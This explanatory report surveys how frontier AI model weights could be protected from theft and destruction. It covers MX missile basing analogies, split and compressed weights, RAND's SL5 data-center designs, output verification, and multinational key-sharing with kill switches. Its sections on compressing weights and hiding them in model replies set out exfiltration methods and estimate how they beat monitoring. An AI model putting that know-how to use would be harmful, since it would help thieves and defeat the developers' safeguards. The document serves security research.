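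| Small submarines | The attacker can't find them at sea | A breakthrough in detecting submarines | $39 billion |
| Aircraft on alert | They take off before the attack arrives | Late warning, or no fuel after several hours | About $40 billion |
| Silos, with launch under attack | The missiles leave before the attack arrives | A false alarm, or no order within minutes | About $20 billion less than the others |

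The submarines would have been the hardest to destroy. Each of the 51 would have carried four missiles, and about 28 submarines, with 112 missiles, would have been at sea at any time. OTA found no existing or foreseeable technology that would have let the Soviets attack the fleet effectively, although it couldn't rule out an unforeseen one. Each submarine would also have been safe from its first day at sea, whereas the shelters would have protected very little until thousands were ready. The drawback was that the first submarine would probably not have been ready until 1990, and the full fleet not until 1994.

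The aircraft would wait at airfields in the middle of the country with two missiles each. Missiles from Soviet submarines could reach the airfields within 15 minutes. If the aircraft took off as soon as a warning came, almost all would survive, but if they left a few minutes late, most could be destroyed. Keeping them in the air all the time would remove that danger but raise the cost to $80 billion to $100 billion.

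OTA also considered more extreme hardening, with bases deep underground, but rejected it partly because getting a missile out would probably take several days after the order to launch. Short-range missile defenses could instead protect the shelters. They would probably shoot down the first warhead aimed at each real missile, so the Soviets would need two for every shelter, or 46 per missile. But the defensive equipment had to look like a missile or a decoy until the attack began, which made concealment even harder.

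If the Soviets built more warheads, the ranking changed. The shelter plan's cost rose to $62 billion against 7,000 warheads and $83 billion against 12,000. The cost of the submarines stayed the same, because extra warheads don't help an attacker who can't find the submarines. Soule and Davison found that the cost of their version of the shelters also rose with the number of Soviet warheads. Preserving 1,000 American warheads would cost $27 billion if the Soviets had 3,900 warheads on their multiple-warhead land-based missiles, $35 billion if they had 5,928 and $63 billion if they had 23,000.

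Both studies also considered whether one cause could defeat several parts of the American arsenal. The United States already had bombers that relied on early warning and submarines that relied on staying hidden. Putting the MX on aircraft would have exposed more of the arsenal to a failure of early warning, and putting it on submarines would have exposed more to a Soviet breakthrough in submarine detection. Shelters had different weaknesses, which was one of the main arguments for them. OTA did not recommend any option, because the choice depended on how much weight Congress gave to each criterion.

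### Chips in place of missiles

The MX is a reasonable stand-in for AI hardware because an attacker can destroy either one but cannot copy it, and an owner who saves half of the missiles or half of the hardware still has something useful. The formula for shelters also applies to computing sites. Splitting one campus into ten sites forces an attacker to use about ten times as many weapons, which may stop a small group but not a state with thousands of missiles.

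Hiding the hardware is much less promising. The shelter plan depended on empty shelters being cheap. By Soule and Davison's figures, an additional shelter cost about $2.5 million, while an MX missile cost about $17 million, excluding development and warheads. A shelter also drew only 10 to 20 kilowatts, so the dummy equipment in all 4,400 decoy shelters would have used between 44 and 88 megawatts. If a developer hid one 100-megawatt data center among 22 decoys, and each decoy had to use as much electricity as the real site, the decoys would waste 2,200 megawatts. Searchers also have ways to find hidden computing sites that don't rely on electricity use.

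A stored missile also needs little outside support. OTA expected missiles in surviving shelters to remain usable for many months on low power. A data center, however, may survive an attack and still stop running because the attacker has destroyed the local power station. Counting surviving buildings, as the MX studies counted surviving shelters, would therefore overstate how much computing the owner still has.

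### Weights in place of missiles

The comparison mostly doesn't apply to weights. The Air Force wanted decoys because it could not afford 4,600 missiles. A developer can put a real copy of its weights at all 23 sites of a cluster for little more than the cost of 22 convincing fakes. If the only danger is destruction, real copies are clearly better than decoys, because they help even when the attacker knows where they all are.

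If the danger is theft, the developer would want a single copy and 22 decoys. A thief who can search 10 of the 23 sites before getting caught has a 10/23, or 43 percent, chance of finding the weights, and gets either the whole model or nothing. By contrast, if the Soviets had destroyed 43 percent of the MX force, the United States would still have had 114 missiles, enough to retaliate. The average number of survivors, which both MX studies used to compare options, is therefore a poor measure of protection against theft, as is the score in the hide-and-seek game.

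A missile can also stay in its shelter for months. In the version that Soule and Davison described, crews would move each missile only a few times a year, for repairs. A developer uses its weights every day, so the shelter plan is at most a model for an offline backup.

The disguise that gave the Air Force so much trouble is easy for a backup. Without the key, an encrypted weights file looks the same as a random file of equal size, so a developer can make 22 decoys in an afternoon. But decoys protect files less well than they protect missiles. A Soviet planner would have had to use a warhead on every empty shelter, while a thief who can reach all 23 files can copy them all and find the real one later if the key leaks.

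## Experiments on partial and compressed weights

A thief with too few cryptographic shares has nothing, but a piece cut from a neural network contains real weights, so a thief who has most of a model could train the missing part instead of stealing it. The probability models left this out by treating any thief with too few pieces as having nothing. Researchers have tested how much training the missing part takes, almost always on small models.

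### Retraining a missing layer

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each with its own weights. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, asked what would happen if two parties each held some of the layers and one tried to do without the other. The researchers, from DeepMind, called this the model completion problem: given all the training data and part of a trained model, how much training does it take to recover the original performance? They defined

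hardness = cost of retraining to a given performance ÷ original cost of reaching that performance,

and used the cheapest retraining method available. At 0 the missing part gives no protection, and at 1 the thief might as well train a new model.

Each experiment involved training a network, resetting one part of it to random values and training it again. The networks were two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet50, and three systems that learn video games by trial and error (A3C, Rainbow and IMPALA). Full recovery took about 40 percent of the original training for AlexNet and about 35 percent for ResNet50, almost regardless of which part was reset. To regain 90 percent of its original improvement over an untrained network, ResNet50 needed only 2 to 15 percent of the training it had first needed to reach that level, while AlexNet needed half.

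The position of the missing part mattered more than its size. In A3C, replacing the first layer, which holds 0.6 percent of the weights, took 68 percent of the original training. Replacing a later layer with 93 percent of the weights took only 34 percent. So a developer that keeps a small part of a model in a separate vault can't judge how much protection this gives by the number of weights in that part.

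Storing training records at the same site as a slice of the weights makes the other slices easier for a thief to replace. Replacing a layer of Rainbow took about 70 percent of its original training, but between 38 and 51 percent when the recorded games of the fully trained system were kept.

These figures are upper limits, because a thief may know a faster method than the ones in the study. Martic and colleagues also expected recovery to be easy if the thief lacks some weights in every layer instead of one whole layer, but they did not test this. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, so if the 40 percent figure held for it, completing a stolen copy would cost about $31 million, which would deter most criminals but not a state.

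### Hiding a fifth of the weights

In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference*, Rizomiliotis, Diou and colleagues (2022) studied whether an owner could encrypt only some of a model's weights and let the server see the rest. A server can run a model on encrypted weights without decrypting them, but the calculation is very slow. In their experiments, the attacker replaced the encrypted weights with zeros, averages or random numbers and then used the resulting model.

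The experiments used two small image classifiers, one that recognizes handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection and one that sorts the tiny color photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The table gives the attacker's best average result, in percentage points above guessing, when the owner hides weights at random.

| Weights hidden | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 71 |
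| 10% | 88 | 33 |
| 20% | 86 | 18 |
| 30% | 84 | 1 |
| 50% | 72 | 1 |

Hiding a fifth of the weights ruined most of the CIFAR-10 model but barely affected the MNIST one. Some of the drop for CIFAR-10 comes from the biases, a small set of extra numbers in each layer, which the owner also hid in every row but the first. Hiding those alone cut the attacker's advantage from 71 to 48 points. (The paper's text gives 48 points for the 10 percent case as well, which contradicts its own table.)

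The two results are compatible because the attacker in this study had too little data to retrain anything, whereas the attacker in the DeepMind study had all the training data. A network missing a fifth of its weights can be useless as it stands and still be easy to repair with the training data.

Neither study provides much evidence about frontier models. The CIFAR-10 network has roughly half a million weights, about a two-millionth of a trillion-weight model, and anyone who wants such a classifier can train one instead of stealing it. Its structure is also different. *SecureInfer* (2025), a design for protecting language models, points out that image networks of this kind tend to organize their processing by layer, while language models spread meaning over many layers and depend on close connections between them. Only tests on language models can show whether this makes a missing layer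 harder to replace or means that the remaining layers contain much of what the thief needs.

### Tests on language models

The few later tests suggest that repairing a language model takes a lot of training, although none used a frontier model. *Taylor Unswift* (2024) withheld weights from Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion weights, and tried to relearn them from the original's outputs. The repaired model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was more than 250, compared with 12.7 for the original. The attempt failed completely, but one failure doesn't show how much training would have been enough.

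Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, measured the same thing for a different kind of theft. In their scenario, volunteers around the world jointly run a model, each holding a block of layers. An attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until it had collected every block. To prevent this, neighboring machines regularly change their weights in ways that cancel out.

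For example, suppose the first machine multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so an input of 1 gives 30. The two machines then agree on a random factor of 2. The first now multiplies by 12 and the second by 2.5, which still gives 30. A thief who combines the old 6 with the new 2.5 gets 15 instead of 30. The real method uses large tables of random numbers instead of single factors, and the machines discard them after each change.

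When the researchers stitched together layers of Llama 3.2 1B from different moments, the result predicted text about as badly as an untrained network. Repairing it to a modest standard took at least 60 percent of the computing needed to reach that standard from scratch. This is substantial protection, given that the thief had every layer, but it falls short of an earlier goal for such systems. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) proposed that extracting a model should cost at least as much as training it.

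By the approximate formulas of Long and colleagues, an attacker with 1 percent of the machines would see all ten blocks, each stored in two copies, after about 50 rounds if the blocks never changed. If the blocks changed every round, the chance of collecting a matching set in that time would be about 1 in 34 billion. As with renewed key shares, this assumes that the attacker can't keep access, since an intruder with lasting access to all ten blocks can copy them at the same moment.

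Evidence on related defenses is less encouraging. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a scheme that repeatedly rotates part of each layer. An attacker could easily undo this for one layer of a small language model, but repairing the whole model was much harder. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes an attack that almost completely reversed several ways of disguising weights in BERT-Base, an older and smaller language model. Unlike a cryptographic share, a disguised slice of the weights is safe only until someone finds such an attack.

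### Slices, shares and a running model

Sites that each hold a slice of the model can run it without combining the slices in one place. The first site runs its layers and sends the intermediate result to the second, and so on. This is an advantage over cryptographic shares, which the owner normally has to recombine before running the model.

| What each site holds | What a thief gets from one site | How the owner runs the model |
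|---|---|---|
| Replica | The whole model | At any site |
| Plain slice | Some working layers | The sites pass results along a chain |
| Slice that keeps changing | Layers that fit only slices from the same moment | The same chain, with slightly more delay |
| Cryptographic share | Nothing | Recombines the shares, which creates a replica |
| Cryptographic share, used without recombining | Nothing | The sites calculate jointly, far more slowly |

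The last row refers to secure multiparty computation, in which sites calculate directly on their shares. In 2018, Martic and colleagues put the overhead at more than 24 times the computing for each multiplication, and at more than 1,000 times for calculating on encrypted weights instead. Rizomiliotis and colleagues measured a smaller slowdown from encrypting weights when the user's input is already encrypted. The multiplications in one type of layer took 20 to 36 times as long with every weight encrypted, and 5 to 8 times as long with a fifth of them encrypted. Even a fivefold slowdown would roughly quintuple the hardware a company needs to serve its customers.

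Most developers therefore run ordinary, decrypted weights. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, explain that these weights are exposed because they sit unchanged in the AI chips' memory for as long as the service runs, often on rented machines. Confidential computing adds about 10 to 20 percent delay but leaves the weights in that memory unencrypted, so someone who can physically probe the chip may still be able to read them. CloakLM scatters the weights around the memory so that a stolen copy is harder to interpret. Jain and colleagues present this as a way to make theft harder, not to keep the weights secret.

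### Running one model across distant sites

The chain of slices avoids a replica but makes the model slow, because each token has to pass through every site before the model can start the next one. If five sites form a loop and a signal takes 20 milliseconds from each to the next, every token needs at least 100 milliseconds for travel alone, which limits a conversation to ten tokens per second. With sites on different continents and 80 milliseconds per step, the limit is 2.5 tokens per second, and a 500-token answer takes more than three minutes. Long and colleagues cite about six tokens per second for an existing system that ran a 70-billion-weight model over the internet.

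The chips don't have to sit idle, because each site can process other conversations while it waits. But a long delay is a serious drawback for a chatbot, and a worse one for an AI agent that produces thousands of tokens before it finishes a task.

Bandwidth is less of a problem. If a model represents each token with 16,384 two-byte numbers, every site sends about 33 kilobytes per token to the next. A service that handles 10,000 tokens per second would need about 2.6 gigabits per second between neighboring sites. In the Llama test, changing the slices every 30 seconds added 0.1 percent to the traffic, 3 percent to the delay and 10 percent to the memory in use. Those figures come from a simulation on one machine, so the overhead could be higher on real networks.

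These figures apply when each site holds complete layers. If the owner instead divided every layer among the sites, the sites would have to exchange results at every layer. With 100 layers and 20 milliseconds per exchange, the exchanges would take two seconds per token.

A chain also stops if any site fails, unless the owner keeps spare copies of each slice. Spare copies reduce the risk of loss but increase the risk of theft.

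### Compression and the time to remove weights

A remote intruder may have to send the weights out slowly to avoid attention. Brown and colleagues studied how much compression would help. Companies already compress their models, but only as far as they can while keeping them fast and accurate. A thief can compress the weights further, accept a much more damaged copy, and repair it later with some more training.

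The experiments used two open models from the Qwen2 family. Compression reduced each weight in the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits to just over one. After a repair that used about 0.01 percent as much text as the original training, the model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent before compression. The larger model, which has seven billion weights, fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at the strongest compression tried on it, about 1.5 bits per weight. However, its repair used only a twentieth as much text as the smaller model's.

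The paper's main claim is that a thief could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss. Tests on working models support roughly the lower end of that range. The higher figures are based mainly on how closely compressed weights matched the originals in larger models, which the researchers did not repair and test in full. Since the match improved with model size, frontier models may well compress better than small ones, but nobody has shown this publicly.

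The study estimates how compression would affect theft by an intruder who hides the weights in a model's ordinary replies to users. It assumes a model of 1.8 trillion weights, or 3.6 terabytes, compressed 32 times, and a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day. Under the study's upper estimates, a text service would leak 0.6 gigabytes per day. At that rate, removing the full model would take about 16 years, and removing the compressed one would take six months. The intruder's chance of never being caught would be 0.2 percent for the full model and 83 percent for the compressed one. If each user also received one image per day, compression would cut the time from four months to four days. The detection rate is little more than a guess, and the calculation leaves out the possibility that a faster leak is easier to notice.

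The number of sites matters because an intruder can send a different part of the file from each replica:

time = size ÷ (leak rate per site × compromised sites).

The removal times below are illustrative and assume two terabytes of weights, a leak of 10 gigabytes per day at each site, and 20-fold compression.

| Compromised sites | Full weights | Compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 days | 10 days |
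| 2 | 100 days | 5 days |
| 5 | 40 days | 2 days |
| 10 | 20 days | 1 day |

Opening more sites does not by itself speed up the theft of weights. If the rate of leakage is proportional to the number of users, and a developer divides the same users evenly among five sites, an intruder who controls one site needs five times as long as at a single large site. A flaw shared by all five sites could remove this advantage by letting the intruder into all of them.

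Stealing from several sites at once is faster, but whether it is also safer for the thief depends on how the sites are monitored. If each compromised site has an independent 1 percent chance per day of detecting the leak, the thief goes undetected with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or 13 percent, whether it uses one site for 200 days or five for 40. If one central team monitors all the sites and has a total detection chance of 1 percent per day, the thief's chance of going undetected with five sites rises to 67 percent. Compressing the weights improves the thief's chance in both cases, raising it to 90 percent when the sites detect leaks independently.

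If the five sites hold slices instead of replicas, the thief must break into all of them, but each site has only a fifth of the file to send. Removing the weights without compression again takes 40 days. Slicing helps by requiring more break-ins, not by slowing the transfer.

### Checking the replies from every site

The owner can also reduce the leak rate. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether the model produced the replies that a server sends out. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so a second computer with the same weights and seed can repeat the calculation. An intruder who hides data in a reply has to change some of its tokens, and the second computer looks for tokens that the model would be very unlikely to choose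 with that seed.

The match is never perfect because chips round numbers slightly differently, so an intruder can still hide some data. In tests on Qwen3-30B, a model with 30 billion weights, the method limited hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of the information sent. In the paper's example, this raises the time needed to remove a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. The model may also lose most of its value during a leak that takes months or years. But compression weakens this defense too, since an intruder who can shrink the file 20 times would need only about ten days.

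The owner has to check the output of every site that serves the model. Suppose the checks cut the leak at each of the five sites from 10 gigabytes to 0.05 gigabytes per day. Removing two terabytes without compression would then take 8,000 days, or 196 days if one site sent its replies unchecked.

The checking computers don't have to be at every site. Rinberg and colleagues separate them from the servers that answer users, so several sites could probably send their replies to one well-protected center. Checking a finished reply is also faster than writing it, because the computer can process all the tokens at once. But the center needs the weights too, so it is one more site with a copy. Checking replies also doesn't stop an insider from copying the weights onto a drive.

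A hidden mark in the weights can help the owner find out where a theft happened. Brown and colleagues embedded a code for the time and data center in one layer, which took a tenth of a second, and could still read the code after further training. They did not test whether a thief could remove it on purpose. If each replica is marked differently, the files no longer match, so the owner loses the simplest check for tampering and has to keep a separate fingerprint for every site.

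## Security designs: few hardened sites or shares in several countries

Running one model across distant sites makes it slow, so most security designers avoid splitting the working weights and focus on where to put them. Some want a few heavily guarded sites under one owner. Another proposal would have several governments share control so that none can take the model for itself. All these designs rest on expert judgment rather than tests against real attackers.

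### The case for fewer copies

In 2024, RAND advised centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems. The main reason is that every extra copy gives a thief another chance, as in the probability models. RAND also expects frontier models to keep growing, which would make them harder to copy unnoticed. To catch the copying, though, the owner has to know which machines hold the weights and watch the traffic leaving each one, which is easier with few machines.

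RAND also assumes that most people who work with weights do not need unrestricted read access to the file. A researcher who can use an interface that returns results but not the weights has less reason to keep a personal copy.

Developers can isolate commercial models only so far, because customers expect them to be online at all times. The advice also doesn't cover the risk that one fire or missile destroys every copy, or specify whether "a limited number" means one site or five.

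In 2025 some developers were still far from following this advice. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers sometimes kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to increasingly confine them to data centers. A laptop with the full weights is a replica at a very poorly guarded site. Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies had roughly reached SL2 and were working toward SL3, while a few perhaps had some SL4 measures and others were much further behind. These were her impressions, since the companies do not publish such ratings.

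### A data center with one-way links

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running trained models. The design has three main technical elements.

The builders first divide the facility's systems into separate parts. If one part receives questions and another holds the weights, an intruder who breaks into the first still has to cross a controlled boundary to reach the weights.

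Data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction, then connect the parts. A diode can be an optical fiber with a light source at one end and only a light sensor at the other, so no software can make it carry data backward. If the incoming link has a diode, a hacker may be able to send malicious code to the model but can't use that link to take anything out or to learn whether the code worked.

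The answers still have to leave by some route, and an intruder could disguise weights as answers, so the design also needs strict rules for what may cross from one part to another. RAND wants formally verified protocols for this. Engineers would state exactly what a protocol may do and prove mathematically that it never does anything else, whereas ordinary testing covers only the cases someone tries. If the rule allows each question one outgoing message of at most 2,000 bytes, a proof can show that the system always obeys the rule, but not that the message is a real answer rather than disguised weights.

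Large programs are very hard to verify in this way, which is one reason to leave out every feature the facility doesn't need. The resulting center has limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but accepts that these constraints make it unsuitable for many other uses. RAND believes such a center could be built today with proven technology, but this is still an engineering judgment, since the next step it recommends is detailed design and prototyping.

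Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, a March presentation about protecting an AI data center from a state. They started from the losses the owner wants to prevent rather than from a list of threats. They then listed the steps a data center performs, cut the unnecessary ones, and set constraints on the rest. Their center has no network connection, runs fixed software, accepts few physical deliveries, and has minimal staff on site. It also works only intermittently and tolerates delays. Such a center would be useless for a consumer chatbot but might be acceptable for analyzing a batch of satellite photographs overnight. Comer and Young concluded that adding security controls to a general-purpose data center provides only limited protection.

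RAND's summary of its design does not specify how many centers an owner should build, although each center that runs the model on its own needs a complete copy. The design's stated aims are confidentiality and integrity. Its restrictions on physical access would help protect a center against intruders but not against a missile strike.

### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force is working on a broader set of rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says the project is meant to give American AI companies the option of reaching SL5, and warns that on their present path they will probably automate AI research before they get there. The group began work in March 2025 and published a preliminary draft a year later. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the option available by 2028 or 2029, so that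 a company could activate it within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

The draft has an outer and an inner layer. The outer layer is a network that has no connection to the outside world but can link several data centers and offices, including one in San Francisco. Thiergart had explained in her talk that it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to the desert to work beside the machines.

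Every connection between facilities passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other. This guards against a flaw in one manufacturer's product, but not against a flaw in a component that both manufacturers buy from the same supplier.

The inner layer consists of what the draft calls weight enclaves, which contain the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. Only tested and signed programs can run there. Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company may have several enclaves at different facilities but may not connect them directly by network, and any large transfer must be made on encrypted drives. The draft therefore permits replicas at several sites but effectively rules out splitting one model across sites and running the parts in sequence.

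Hardware also limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if an intruder controls all the software. Suppose the owner wants the theft of a two-terabyte model to take at least ten years. The limit would be

2 terabytes ÷ 10 years = about 6,300 bytes per second.

At three bytes per token, that allows about 2,100 tokens per second, or 42 conversations at once at 50 tokens per second each. If the thief can compress the weights 20-fold, the same ten-year delay allows only two conversations at once. The limit applies to each enclave separately, so an intruder who controls several enclaves with replicas can again finish stealing the weights sooner.

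Such an enclave could hardly serve the public, but the draft's main use case is a company whose models do research internally. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's reasoning text from its answers, or sending out only high-level plans for experiments that weaker models then carry out. They acknowledge that the method works only if the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave.

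Training is harder to fit into this arrangement. Chips that train one model together normally exchange large updates after every step, and a slow link between enclaves can't carry them. The draft mentions a speculative alternative for reinforcement learning, where couriers take drives between sites to synchronize the training once a day. One of the draft's main open questions is whether encryption could make long-distance links safe enough to relax the rule.

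The physical rules come largely from American standards for rooms where officials handle secret intelligence. The rooms have no windows unless safety codes require them, shielding blocks radio signals, and interlocking doors stop anyone from following an employee inside. At least two authorized people must be present at all times. The requirements depend on whether the company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys or also other harms, such as sabotage. The draft lists availability as an aim, but a shielded room gives little protection against bombs.

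The draft also splits secrets within a site. Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights, and the company can enforce this by giving each of them a share of a cryptographic secret. This protects against a single corrupt employee without sending shares to other cities.

Much of the standard is unfinished, and version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and special hardware. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help. They also note that the memory protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and that commercial designs do not aim to withstand physical attacks.

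Other security experts also give hardware a high priority. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues consulted more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first in importance, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. None of the top ten priorities concerned the number of sites. If chips reliably protected the weights inside them, each additional site would add less risk of theft, so progress on hardware could weaken the case for centralization.

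The US government is at an early stage too. The program for a July 2026 NIST workshop lists talks on the Task Force's standard and on a separate RAND standard for SL3 (NIST, 2026). That month, NIST also released an initial public draft of its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which covers threats and security gaps and makes some basic recommendations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national effort to reach the highest level. Nevo also led the 2024 RAND study from which the Task Force takes its definition of SL5. The broad agreement among these designs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent groups would be.

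### Keeping weights where inspectors can see them

Governments might also want to confine weights so that they can check each other's compliance with a treaty on AI. Scher and Thiergart (2024) examined ways to do this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. For many agreements, inspectors would have to monitor every running copy of a model. A promising approach, in their view, is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data center and to monitor that data center closely.

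Inspectors at one site can't detect a copy of the weights elsewhere, so a single leak can defeat the monitoring. A developer with copies in ten countries would need ten inspection arrangements, each with its own political difficulties. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that chips are easier to track if fewer governments have to cooperate.

Scher and Thiergart also propose limiting the bandwidth in and out of groups of chips, for example groups of 128. The chips could exchange data quickly within a group but very slowly with the outside. The outside connection would be fast enough to send and receive text but too slow to take part efficiently in a large training run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart propose this limit to stop a country from secretly training a model, but it could also slow the theft of weights.

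Monitoring conflicts with concealment, because foreign inspectors need to know where the data center is, and their governments could then aim missiles at it. The MX planners faced a similar problem when they tried to let the Soviet Union count the missiles without revealing which shelters held them. A data center that foreign inspectors visit therefore has to rely on protection other than secrecy about its location.

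Most of the mechanisms in the study still need years of development. Inspectors with cameras could start sooner, but only if the countries let them in.

### Shares and data centers in several countries

All the designs described so far leave a great deal of power with whoever controls the site. If a government takes over the only data center that holds a model, thick walls and one-way links may help the government keep others out.

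Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project structure meant to prevent this. It defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. The project's nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of its computing hardware would be in the United States and half in other founding countries.

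The founders would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and at least two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted edition of the same proposal, suggests Shamir's secret sharing or a similar method. With nine founders, any six shares would be enough. If each share had an independent 10 percent chance of being stolen by the same thief, the thief would get at least six shares 0.006 percent of the time. If each instead had an independent 10 percent chance of being lost, the founders would be unable to decrypt the model 0.8 percent of the time.

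Leaders of all the founding countries would also have access to kill switches for the data centers. Forethought says both measures are meant to stop the United States from defecting, for example by taking full control of the data centers once the project has created AGI. The proposal relies on very strong information security for a separate aim, preventing theft by countries outside the project.

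The measures protect differently against an outside thief and a founder acting alone.

| Measure | Outside thief | Founder that takes over the sites on its territory |
|---|---|---|
| A few hardened sites in one country | Few places to attack | The host can take everything |
| A key split among the founders | Protects stored copies | The host can't decrypt a stored copy alone but can seize a running model |
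| Data centers in several countries | More places to attack if each runs the model | The other founders keep their hardware |
| Kill switches | Can stop a theft only if someone reacts in time | Can deny the host the hardware, but not weights it has already copied |

Half of the project's hardware would be on American territory, and the split key does not protect a running model. A host that seized a running data center would not need another founder's share of the key. The kill switches would have to work before the host could disable them or copy the weights elsewhere.

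A plain 6-of-9 split also doesn't match the project's voting rules. Major decisions require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, so the United States, with 52 percent of the equity, could block any of them. But six other founders could combine their shares and decrypt the model without American consent. The project could prevent this by requiring an American share for every decryption, but losing that share would then lock everyone out.

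Kill switches create a risk of sabotage. Suppose any of nine founders could shut down the whole project, and each had an independent 2 percent yearly chance of doing so by mistake or because a hacker had gained access. The chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in a year would be 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 percent. Requiring two founders to act together would lower it to 1.3 percent but make it harder to respond to a sudden takeover.

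The annotated edition offers another version because the United States might reject the first. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only its own. If the United States owned half and the other eight founders divided the rest equally, a mistake by one of the eight would destroy about 6 percent of the hardware. Accidents would do less damage, but each small founder would also have much less power to stop a takeover.

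Placing sites in several countries could make theft more likely if all of those sites run the model. The project could reduce this risk by bringing every site up to the same security standard or by running its most valuable models at only a few sites. But Forethought itself lists weaker information security as a possible drawback of involving countries other than the US.

Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable. The proposal would split the weights only if this is technically feasible. The design is valuable because it addresses a takeover by the host government, which the American plans for highly secure data centers mostly leave out.

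### Which assets and work can go abroad

A developer can place different parts of its computing under different rules. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (August 2026) is a scoping paper on which assets and types of work the United States can allow in which countries, and under what conditions. It doesn't answer these questions yet. Brookings plans to publish a series of papers over the following nine months, with funding from Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org.

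AI infrastructure abroad already plays an important part in serving users worldwide. Brookings explains that serving users from a nearby site can reduce delay and bandwidth costs, while training depends much less on location. Serving users is therefore the work with the strongest commercial reason to move abroad, but it complicates security because each site that serves a frontier model normally has to hold a full copy of its weights.

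The benefit of hosting a model near its users depends on the application. Light takes about 100 milliseconds to travel 10,000 kilometers through optical fiber and back. For a 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second, this adds a tenth of a second to a ten-second wait. But an AI agent that makes 100 exchanges with a user's local software, one after another, would be delayed by ten seconds. A developer could keep its best model in its home country for long written answers and place a smaller, less sensitive one abroad for tasks that need a quick response.

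Brookings regards facilities that develop frontier models, including those that run models for research, as particularly risky to place overseas. They concentrate chips, software, training data and weights in one place, and a rival with access to them could quickly gain a strategic advantage. Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips are also small enough to smuggle, while Cerebras's WSE-3 is much harder to steal.

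Local law may also let even a friendly government force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Such a government could get little of use by seizing an encrypted backup whose key is held in other countries. A data center that runs the model is more exposed, because the weights are in use there and local staff must obey local courts.

The host also gains leverage as more computing moves to its territory. A developer can delete a replica in minutes and send another elsewhere, but it can't move a power connection or a building. In a dispute, the developer may have to choose between accepting the host's demands and losing much of its capacity. Brookings compares this with the world's dependence on Taiwan for advanced chips, but says AI data centers are unlikely to become as concentrated.

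These risks depend on who operates the site, what work it does and how closely the host's interests match those of the United States. Physical attack is harder to address by contract than seizure by the host government, because the host can't guarantee that nobody will bomb the site, as the strikes on data centers in the Gulf in March 2026 showed. Brookings notes that underground construction, air defense and jamming equipment are expensive and may not reliably stop a sustained attack by cheap drones or a strike on the power supply.

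## Feasibility studies of hidden data centers

A developer might try to keep a site's address secret instead of paying for air defense. How hard this is depends on what the developer wants to hide.

A copy of the weights is easy to hide because it can be kept on an unpowered drive in a drawer. The hardware to run a copy is only slightly harder to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips fit in a 12-meter container, with no cooling equipment that would attract attention. Since a two-terabyte model needs more than 25 H100s, one container could run about three copies, which might be enough for a research team but not for millions of customers.

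Training a frontier model or serving one to the public takes a data center campus. Researchers measure a campus's size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its peak performance. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a guide to the research institute's database of large AI sites, reports that the leading data centers had 100,000 H100-equivalents in mid-2024. The institute put the largest of 2026, xAI's Colossus 2, at 1.4 million.

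Most public research on hiding data centers comes from people who want to verify treaties that limit AI. It covers cases where a state secretly keeps chips it should have declared, while inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies look for them. It does not cover whether hiding a data center protects model weights from thieves, but a large data center gives off the same signs whoever is looking.

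### Power and heat

Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. The load is also unusually steady, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night. An electricity company could find such a customer in its records, but the same search would also turn up smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, some with a capacity of up to 500 megawatts.

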